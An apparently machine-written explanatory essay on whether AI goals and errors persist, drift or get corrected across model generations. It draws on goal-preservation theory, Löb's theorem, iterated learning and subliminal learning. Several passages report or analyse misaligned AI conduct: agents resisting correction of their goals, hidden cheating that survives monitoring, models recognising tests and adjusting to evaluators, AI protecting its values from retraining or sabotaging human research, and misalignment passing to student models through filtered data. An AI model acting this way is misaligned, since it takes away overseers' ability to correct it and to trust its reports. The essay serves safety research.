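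Correcting errors can even increase the share that stays hidden. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that penalising only the cheating a monitor detects can favour concealed cheating over honest work.

The repair may also depend on a faulty model. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will need AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Some alignment plans depend on such help. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike had earlier proposed concentrating on aligning models just capable enough to do alignment research and not dangerous themselves. If the model that helps write the repair has the fault, it may overlook or protect that fault.

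Suppose the repair chance starts at 0.05 but halves with each generation that the fault survives, because the faulty models take over more of the checking. Then only about one failure in ten is ever repaired, and 36 percent of lineages have failed after 500 generations, close to the 39 percent with no repair. To prevent this, people or models from outside the lineage must do some of the checking, and they must not share the fault.

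### Christiano's view in 2026

Christiano sounds less hopeful than he did in 2017. On 9 November 2026, he gave the first of three Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety, in Toronto. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. He thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, but called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

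He also said any such number is a subjective opinion, and his own have varied. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published a week after the first lecture, that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

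In the lecture, Christiano described the available fixes for current training methods as "promising but partial" and said that developers may need to slow down or stop. He had told journalists in October that reinforcement learning from human feedback is extremely difficult to scale and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, called the method a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people.

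He also doubts the methods for catching faults. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports his view that nobody has yet shown that weaker models can reliably supervise stronger ones, or that monitoring a model's written reasoning is enough. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in the third lecture he warned, like Clark, that AI systems can recognise a test, and said that they already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator.

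The basin argument assumes a system that already wants correction, so these warnings are consistent with it. A system trained to get high scores may start outside the basin, because it has a reason to hide any fault that raises its score. Patel summarises Christiano as saying that better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few model generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving their successors, but this would leave the most important repair to models whose own goals may be flawed.

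## The view that capable systems preserve their goals, mistakes included

Before Soares and Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent would protect its preferences, Omohundro (2008) had concluded in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. If he is right, an error in those goals stops growing or shrinking once a system is capable enough to protect it.

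The argument assumes that a system judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has. Suppose an AI agent aims to make as many paperclips as possible and could rewrite itself to make staples instead. It predicts that the rewrite would lead to more staples and fewer paperclips, which is a worse outcome by its present goal. The agent would therefore reject the rewrite, even if its designers had wanted staples all along.

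The size of the lasting error depends on when the system becomes able to protect its goals. Suppose a lineage starts 0.3 off target and developers remove a tenth of the remaining error in each generation. If the system begins to protect its goals after ten generations, the lineage stays 0.10 off target, compared with 0.04 if it begins after twenty.

Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that a system will have them unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Christiano's corrigible agent is one attempt to do so. Omohundro also discusses exceptional systems that would want to change their goals. For example, an agent vulnerable to blackmail might achieve more of its present goal if it really came to hate giving in and could convince potential blackmailers of this. It might even arrange to switch back to its original goal later.

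A goal also has to be definite before an agent can preserve it. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a system that should play both chess and checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each. He expects self-improving systems to clarify such conflicting goals. An error can enter here too, because a system that gets the balance slightly wrong would then protect the wrong balance.

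### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, the agent does two things at each step. It acts in the world, and it chooses the goal or the policy (the rule for picking actions) that it will use at the next step. It can make any change at any time. A utility function, u, scores each step between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, giving less weight to later ones:

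total value = u(1) + γ·u(2) + γ²·u(3) + …

The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a score one step from now counts nine-tenths as much as the same score now.

The three kinds of agent differ in how they predict and judge the future. A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have by then. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but overlooks how a rewrite would change its later behaviour. A realistic agent foresees that change and judges it by its present goal.

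One of the paper's examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug allows it to replace its goal with a function that returns the top score whatever happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent would win 60 percent of its games if it kept its goal, and 5 percent if it replaced it, because its moves would no longer affect its score. The three agents would value the options like this:

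| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.60 | 1.00 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.05 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly by its original goal, it will continue to do so however often it rewrites itself. Suppose it considers a new policy that would act worse in some situation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, this flaw lowers the new policy's expected value below that of the present policy, so the agent keeps the present one. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may still make changes that do no harm by its present goal, such as speeding up its code.

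Bill Hibbard proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that rewrites itself only when it expects a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition, so their agent can choose at random between equally good options without harming its performance.

Under the theorem, the agent keeps its original goal whether or not that goal is the right one. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. The same problem affects agents that learn their goals from people over time. Further learning can look like a loss when judged by the agent's current, half-learned goal, so the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also does not rule out other kinds of cheating. The chess agent would keep its goal of winning, but it might still alter the chess program to report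 a win.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to real systems. The theorem assumes an agent that chooses perfectly, knows fully what a rewrite will do, and stores its goal as an explicit function. A language model meets none of these conditions. In experiments, some current models have acted in ways that would protect their values from retraining, but this behaviour varies widely between models and test conditions.

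### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A realistic agent has to foresee the effects of a rewrite, which is hard if its successor will reason better. The agent can't work out every choice the successor will make, so it has to trust the successor's way of reasoning. In their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined whether an agent could establish this trust by proof. A design tiles if an agent of that design is willing to build another of the same design, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, agents that share the same axioms could base their trust on a proof that their successors' conclusions will be true.

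Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The agent knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. To conclude that the action really will be safe, it needs one more principle:

If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

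Anyone who trusts T would accept this principle, but the logician Martin Löb had shown in 1955 that a theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can also prove P. The agent can therefore establish the principle only for actions it can prove safe. It would have to check each of the successor's choices itself, which defeats the purpose of building a better reasoner.

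Adding the principle to T as an axiom for every statement P makes things worse. The enlarged theory, T′, would contain "if T′ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1, and from that every other statement. An agent using T′ could therefore prove that any action was safe.

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T(0) be ordinary arithmetic. T(1) adds the assumption that whatever T(0) proves is true, T(2) adds the same assumption about T(1), and so on. An agent using T(100) can trust a successor that uses T(99), which can trust one that uses T(98). After 100 generations the lineage reaches T(0), which can't justify trust in any further successor of this kind. The goal never changes, but each generation can prove less about how to achieve it.

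Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for designs that avoid this decline. In one, called parametric polymorphism, the agents reason about an unspecified number instead of a fixed level, so they can all use the same theory. A comment under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* confirms that such an agent can always build another of its kind, but the guarantees it can give depend on that unspecified number.

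Other designs keep their full strength but run into the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an agent has to make sure someone eventually presses a button. It proves that its successor will make sure of this, so it doesn't press the button itself. The successor reasons the same way about the next agent, and no agent ever presses the button. A successful design therefore has to keep agents from trusting their successors too much or too little.

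### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, proved some first results of this kind, which they describe as mathematical sketches. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have committed to before knowing which situation they would face. Such an agent should have little reason to rewrite itself, because it already acts as its earlier self would have wished.

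The simplest of the theorems covers an agent that chooses its responses to every situation in a single calculation. The theorem assumes that the agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Any plan in which the agent rewrites itself then has an equally good counterpart in which it doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But this agent makes every decision at the start, so it never has to trust a decision made later.

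A more realistic agent decides about one situation at a time, without knowing exactly what it will choose in the others. Demski and colleagues showed that this agent, too, never strictly prefers a rewrite, but they needed much stronger assumptions. They assumed that each rewrite can change only one response and cannot set off further rewrites. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem rules out only a strict preference, so the agent might still accept a rewrite that looks exactly as good as no change.

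A real agent also has too little computing time to work out everything that follows from what it knows, including how it will reason later. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to statements the agent hasn't yet worked out. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from them. The probabilities become more accurate with more computing time, including those about the system's own later beliefs.

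This solves part of the problem, because the agent can now reason about itself without contradiction. But Demski and colleagues report that logical induction doesn't support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. The agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it would be following commitments based on poor judgment. It also assigns probabilities to only a finite list of statements at a time, and a full description of its own beliefs is too long to be on the list. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a solution to the length problem. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine the two theories produced a poor version of the decision theory and no theorem about trust. For agents with limited computing time, Demski and his co-authors offer only conjectures.

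A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this line of research, suggests that researchers could assume one level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest of the system becomes very powerful. This would set aside the hardest part of the problem, because the agent would never have to approve changes to the part of itself that approves changes.

The Löbian obstacle does not imply that goals will drift. An agent that insists on proof may refuse to build a successor, in which case its goals stay as they are. An agent that accepts less than proof takes a small risk each time it builds one, and the risks add up as in Clark's calculation. To keep the total risk over a billion rewrites at 1 percent, the chance of failure per rewrite could be only about one in a hundred billion.

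### When the agent makes small mistakes

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model as Everitt and colleagues but drops the assumption of perfect rationality. In this version, the agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too heavily.

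For each imperfection, they calculated the most value an agent could lose from a given step onwards, compared with what it could have achieved, with value measured by the correct goal. They use this loss as a stand-in for misalignment, although it measures performance rather than a change in the goal. In the table, ε is the size of the imperfection and t is the step. No loss can exceed 1/(1 − γ), the value of a perfect score at every step.

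| Imperfection | Largest possible loss from step t | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | Exponential |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | None |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | None |
| Too much discounting | Depends on the correct and the actual discount factor | None |

The second row fits Omohundro's argument exactly. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still chooses perfectly by that function, so it has no reason to accept a rewrite that would do worse by it. The error is therefore permanent, but it doesn't grow. If the function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.9, the agent can lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, and that limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1.

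An agent that chooses imperfectly, by contrast, may accept successors that eventually stop pursuing its goal. In this model, an agent is nearly perfect if its plan comes within ε of the best possible total, as valued from the start. Suppose γ is again 0.9, so that the best total is 10, and ε is 0.1, or 1 percent of that. At each step the agent can work, which scores 1, or idle, which scores 0. It could choose successors that work for 44 steps and then idle forever. Valued at step 45, the idling loses the full 10. Valued from the start, the loss is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted 0.1, so the plan still counts as nearly perfect.

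An agent that was nearly perfect at every step and could not rewrite itself would also have to stay within 0.1 of the best total at step 45, so it could not idle. If an agent can rewrite itself, only the first agent has to meet that standard, and it may hand over to a successor that doesn't.

The worst possible loss grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, about 1.11 in this example. It rises from 0.1 at the start to 0.29 after ten steps, 0.82 after twenty and 2.4 after thirty. Making the agent more careful, with an ε ten times smaller, only delays the earliest possible idling from 44 steps to 66. Making it more patient, with a γ of 0.99 and the permitted loss still at 1 percent of the best total, delays it to 459 steps.

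These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would perform this badly. Their model lets the agent rewrite itself in any way, and no one ever corrects it. The model also sets a strict limit on the size of the errors, and they expect random errors could lead to quite different results.

Whether the loss matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care less about later steps, they lose at most 0.1 by their own standard. But they may have added discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case, they would care about step 45 as much as step 1, and they would lose everything after step 44 because of the agent's small mistake at the start.

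### Storing goals digitally

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, could make it possible to hold a set of goals fixed for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions change partly because their members die and new members learn the old values imperfectly. Digital systems don't have to age, can copy themselves exactly, and can use error correction, which compares redundant copies of the same information to find and repair damage.

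Adding copies of a file can make lasting errors very rare. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping in a year, and a computer resets every bit once a year to the value that most copies have. With three copies, a file of a billion bits would still pick up about 3,000 errors a year. With 21 copies, the chance of even one error in a million years would be less than one in a trillion. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so they would have to be in different places, and no single fault or attack could be able to reach most of them.

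The file could contain a written statement of the goals, or all the weights of an AI system. Its owners could then compare later copies with the original and replace any that had changed. They could also run the original system again to settle disputes about what the goals require.

Error correction protects everything in a model's file, including mistakes in its goals, but it can't guarantee that a new model has the same goals. A more capable successor has different weights, and error correction provides no way to identify which of the differences affect its goals. Even a perfect copy may act differently in a situation that the original never faced. The case for lock-in is therefore strongest for an institution that already dominates the world, because no competitor can force it to replace its systems with more capable ones.

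### When an AI can't align its successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. If an AI can't make sure that a more capable successor would share its goals, it has reason not to build one, and Salib thinks it may refuse to.

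Salib explains why an AI might fail to pass on its goals even if it gives its successor a copy of its own objective function, the code that determined its rewards in training. Suppose developers reward a system for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal into that shape. It trains a successor on the same objective, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The developers would consider the successor an improvement, even though it fails by the older system's goal. To pass on what it actually values, the older system would have to find its own goals among billions of weights, which people can't yet do.

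Exact copies would avoid this problem, but they might become rivals. If the system values the metal it bends itself, each copy will value its own bending and compete for the same metal. Salib considers faster hardware a safer improvement, although building it might require a project as large as a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities. Salib considers it easiest to recognise the danger of a misaligned successor, harder to build a more capable one, and hardest to align it. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI systems gain these abilities in the same order, they will see the danger before they can improve themselves, and will wait until they have solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off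 at around human-level ability if AI systems can influence it.

AI systems may have little choice about whether to improve. People could continue to build more capable models, and competition between AI systems could push them to improve despite the danger to their goals. Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because there may be few of them at first and they could show one another their code. They might even sabotage human research to slow it down. Present models help to build their successors, as Anthropic's coding figures show, but people direct that work, so it is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it could decide for itself.

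The argument also assumes that the AI has enough to lose by building a successor with different goals. Suppose a system expects to achieve 10 percent of its goal on its own, 90 percent with a successor that shares the goal, and nothing with one that doesn't. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance that it shares the goal is above 11 percent. Salib points out that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. A system that foresaw this might expect to achieve only 1 percent of its goal on its own, so a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough. A system could therefore care about its goal and, for that reason, build a successor that probably wouldn't share it. Goals could change repeatedly over a lineage of such systems, even though each system would rather have kept its own.

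## The view that repeated learning returns to the learner's own tendencies

A lineage's goals can also change without any system choosing to change them. If each model learns from examples that the previous one produced, it must rely on its own tendencies to fill in whatever the examples leave open. Over many generations, these small additions can outweigh what developers taught the first model.

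Researchers who study how languages evolve call this process iterated learning. In Simon Kirby's 2001 model, the first learner sees examples, such as sentences and their meanings, and infers a rule that could have produced them. It uses the rule to produce new examples, and the next learner sees only those. This resembles the restart arrangement because only data passes from one learner to the next.

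Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if the learners follow Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives each possible rule h before seeing any examples. After seeing the examples d, it gives each rule a new probability, called the posterior:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) · P(h).

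P(d | h) is the probability of seeing those examples if h were the rule. A learner needs less evidence to adopt a rule with a higher prior probability. The prior covers everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a rule, including earlier experience, limited memory and the learning algorithm.

The posterior usually leaves several rules possible, so the learner must choose one. Suppose it samples, picking each rule with a chance equal to that rule's posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the chance that a learner holds a given rule approaches that rule's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed. The first set of examples enters the chain only once, but the prior affects the result in every generation.

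The proof requires that a chain of learners can eventually get from any rule to any other. If two rules never produce the same example and no one makes mistakes, each learner copies its teacher's rule exactly and the rule never changes. So whether a lineage preserves its goals or returns to its prior depends partly on how well the examples distinguish between possible goals.

### An example with a proportion

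Suppose developers want a model to correct users' mistakes 90 percent of the time and let trivial ones pass. Each new model sees 90 examples of its predecessor's behavior and estimates the rate from them. Its prior is a Beta(5,5) distribution, a curve over the proportions from 0 to 1 that peaks at 0.5. This prior has the same effect as ten extra examples, five with a correction and five without. If k of the 90 real examples contain a correction, the new model's average estimate is

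(5 + k)/100.

If the predecessor's rate is p, then k averages 90p, and the expected rate in the next generation is

0.05 + 0.9p.

The expected gap from the prior mean of 0.5 therefore shrinks by 10 percent each generation, leaving 35 percent of the initial gap after ten. The table compares a lineage that starts at the correct rate with one that starts 0.10 too low.

| Generation | Starts at the correct rate | Starts with an error | Difference |
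|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.639 | 0.605 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.549 | 0.536 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.0005 |

The initial error almost disappears, but both lineages end up about 0.40 below the target, so the last column alone could give the false impression that the process corrects errors. In the earlier recursion for error, the gain is 0.9 and the push is −0.04 per generation, so the error settles at −0.04/(1 − 0.9) = −0.40, which is the distance from the target to the prior mean.

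These figures are averages over many lineages. If the learners sample, the rate in a single lineage never stops changing. In the long run it is typically about 0.15 above or below 0.5, which is the spread of the prior.

More data slows the change. With 990 examples per generation instead of 90, the gain is 0.99 and the gap takes 69 generations to halve instead of about seven, but the average still ends up at 0.5. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, showed that a chain choosing from a discrete set of languages can keep what it was taught if each training session is slightly longer than the last. In the example here, if the number of examples started at 90 and rose by 10 percent each generation, about 30 percent of the initial gap would never fade.

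### Learners that pick the most probable rule

A learner might instead always choose the rule with the highest posterior probability, and the prior can then have a much larger effect. Griffiths and Kalish point out that some common ways of training neural networks can be interpreted as choosing rules this way.

They illustrate this with two rules, A and B, and learners that each see one example. Suppose the prior gives A a probability of 0.6, the two rules agree in half of all situations, and learners produce a wrong example 5 percent of the time. If the learners sample, 60 percent of them hold A in the long run. If they always pick the more probable rule, about 95 percent do. The results differ because when an example fits both rules equally well, a sampling learner picks A 60 percent of the time, while the other kind always picks A.

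With these figures, any prior probability for A between 0.5 and 0.95 gives the same result. A preference of 51 to 49 could therefore become about 95 to 5. In simulations with more rules, Griffiths and Kalish found that giving each learner more examples weakened this effect, because the evidence could then support a less favored rule.

### Experiments with people and small networks

Kalish and colleagues (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested this prediction on people. Participants learned a relationship between two quantities from examples, and their answers became the examples for the next participant. The chains converged on the participants' biases, as predicted. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, people's answers formed a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship the first person had learned.

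Small neural networks can behave similarly. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten simple networks each. The networks learned quantifiers, which are words or phrases like "some" and "at least three". They learned monotone quantifiers more easily. "At least three" is monotone because it stays true when more things are added, while "an even number of" may become false. Chains that began with random quantifiers came to produce monotone ones.

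### Applying the theory to language models

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to language models. In its setup, learners pick the most probable rule, and in each generation a person, program or another model can reject some of the rules. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, the learners eventually settle on one rule, a peak of the prior among the rules that remain. This can be useful if a model slightly prefers a good rule to a bad one, because repeated learning makes the good rule dominate. But if there are two good rules, the learners lose one of them.

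The team first tested this on a puzzle about which of five objects switch on a light. A model saw some examples, stated a rule, and used the rule to write examples for the next generation. Its weights stayed fixed, so it learned only from the text in its prompt. There were 243 possible rules, and the model ended up assigning almost all of its probability to one of them.

The researchers then biased the model by renaming one object "screen" and telling the model to turn off the screen after the experiment, an instruction unrelated to the light. They tried six prompts that created biases of different strengths. When the examples gave only weak evidence against the bias, five of the six chains became almost certain that the screen did not switch on the light.

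In another version, the chain started from eight examples that fit two different rules, one with the planted bias and one without. The table shows how many of the eight examples the final rule explained on average and how often it contained the bias. In the runs with a check, a program compared each proposed rule with the original examples, and the model revised its rule based on the result.

| Model | Examples explained, no check | Examples explained, with check | Bias present, no check | Bias present, with check |
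|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 4.8 | 7.7 | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 5.6 | 7.4 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 | 7.5 | 90% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 | 6.5 | 20% | 30% |

The check kept the rules closer to the original evidence, but a check like this can only catch errors that contradict the original data. The eight examples were consistent with the bias, so the check didn't remove it.

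The same pattern appeared when the models had no explicit rule to state. Ren and colleagues had them invent acronyms, starting from 20 examples, and counted how many of the new acronyms were common words. The share rose from 20 percent to 94 percent in one chain and from 10 percent to 44 percent in another. When the researchers passed along only uncommon acronyms, the share finished between 22 and 50 percent.

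Their last experiment used preference training, which does change the model's weights. In each round, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights wrote several responses to each prompt, another language model ranked them for helpfulness, and the first model was trained on the best and worst responses using direct preference optimization. Responses grew longer over the rounds. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth and kept helpfulness high, but a stricter demand for short answers made the trained model much less helpful.

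Ren and colleagues interpret the growing length as the model amplifying its own bias. But if the judge also favored long answers, the judge caused some of the growth. The theory assumes that all learners start with the same prior, and these learners did not, because the model kept its weights between rounds.

### The telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens to a text when language models repeatedly rewrite it. It started with 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. A model rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it, then passed the result to another copy of itself. The study used six models and three tasks, with five chains for each combination of text, model and task, for a total of 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity,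 reading difficulty and length at every step.

To find where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line that predicted the final value of each measure from its initial value:

final = I + s · initial.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the value I/(1 − s), called an attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Here s is the gain over all 50 steps, so an s of 0.35 would mean 35 percent of the initial difference between two texts remained at the end.

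Every combination of model, task and measure had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to near zero. Attractors were stronger when the task left the model more freedom. For example, one text was an angry message to a former friend. It was still a message ending a friendship after GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, but after 50 continuations it had become a tribute to someone who had died. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a learner's own tendencies matter more when the examples constrain it less.

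The result after one step did not always predict the later outcome. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

The straight-line method estimates a single attractor, so it can't describe the texts from two Llama models, whose positivity settled into two separate clusters. Perez and colleagues avoid calling these tendencies priors because they doubt that language models have priors in the way people do. Since the models' weights never changed, the experiment measured changes in text and provides little evidence about changes in a lineage's goals.

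### Retraining from the same starting model

Guo and colleagues came closer to the original theory by retraining models. They ran ten generations with Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 billion weights. For each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the same base model on 50,000 passages from the previous one. One set of chains began with ordinary text and another with artificial text with perfectly regular grammar.

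They measured how closely similarity in meaning correlated with similarity in sentence structure. With Llama 2, this score started at 0.41 for ordinary text and 0.52 for regular text, and ended at 0.31 and 0.33. The gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, as expected if both chains were converging on the same prior. But the score for ordinary text was still falling, from 0.38 in the seventh generation to 0.31 in the tenth, so the experiment doesn't show where it would have stopped.

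The chains also made English verbs more regular. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived all ten. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of people and language models developing an artificial language together, argues that such drift gradually adapts text to models' preferences instead of people's.

### Does a language model have a known prior?

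To predict where a lineage will end up, researchers would need to know its prior, which they can't read from a network's weights. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) estimates the prior from the end point of a chain of prompts. This is a practical way to discover a model's tendencies, but the same end point can't also be evidence that chains converge on the prior. To test that properly, researchers would need to estimate the prior in one way and use the estimate to predict the outcome of a different chain.

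The paper also warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that ignoring the difference can lead to model collapse. A model's tendencies vary with its instructions, as the screen prompt and the three telephone tasks showed. A lineage might therefore return to one tendency when writing code and another when giving advice.

The theory is also hard to refute with a short experiment. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits in models. When each generation restarted from the same model, the traits mostly faded or stayed constant, and either result is compatible with convergence at some speed.

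Successive generations may not share a prior, because developers change the architecture, pretraining data and later training. Ren and colleagues accept that their analysis doesn't strictly apply when a stronger model learns from a weaker one, although it might hold partially if both trained on similar text. In the example with a proportion, if the prior mean alternated between 0.5 and 0.7, the average rate would settle close to 0.6. If the prior mean instead rose by 0.01 every generation, the average rate would lag about ten generations behind it. Real models may not average so neatly. When Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in one chain, the chain's attractor was often, but not always, between the two models' own attractors.

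Information from outside the lineage also changes where the average rate settles. If nine of the 90 examples in each generation came from people who corrected mistakes at the intended rate of 0.9, the average would settle at 0.69 instead of 0.5. Even if all 90 came from people, the average would be 0.86, because the prior would still count as much as ten examples.

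## Do traits last when each model learns from the previous one's outputs?

An error lasts across generations only if each model passes it on to the next, which can happen even when the training data are unrelated to the error. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers that the other model generated. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

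van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and describe its design. The researchers first give a teacher model a trait, for example by writing that it loves owls in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and a filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the owl instructions, trains on the rest. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it names owls more often than a control student that trained on numbers from an ordinary copy.

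*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the number data and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Cloud's team also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) report that student models inherited misalignment from their teachers, as well as a harmless love of owls. A developer could therefore remove every visible sign of misalignment from a model's output and still pass some of it on to a model trained on that output.

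The effect mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. The outside models that taught Olmo 3 much of its reasoning don't share its base, so a hidden trait was less likely to pass to it than if the teacher had been an earlier version of the same model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites later work in which traits did pass between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

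### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and a small change t to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. For a given prompt, let J be the table of how much each part of the output moves when each weight moves slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·t. Training shrinks the squared size of this gap, and one small training step changes the student's weights by

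s = η·Jᵀ·J·t.

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the two changes together, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether they point the same way:

t·s = η·|J·t|².

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student's step can point partly in the direction of the teacher's change or at right angles to it, but not against it. The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of the prompt, so this holds for number sequences as well as questions about birds.

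In the theorem, the teacher changes by training on a loss, a score that falls as the model gets closer to a goal such as loving owls. A small enough step toward imitating the teacher can't raise the student's score on that loss, even though the student never trains on it. If the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's, the gap between their outputs also includes every other difference between the two models, and the argument no longer rules out an increase in the loss.

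The theorem's guarantee is weak, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the teacher's change is (3, 1), and the output on a number prompt rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 2 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output changes by 3 − 2 = 1, and the student's step is proportional to (1, −2). The overlap with the teacher's change is positive, as the theorem requires, but the student's second weight falls while the teacher's rose. A test that mostly reflected the second weight would show the student becoming less like its teacher.

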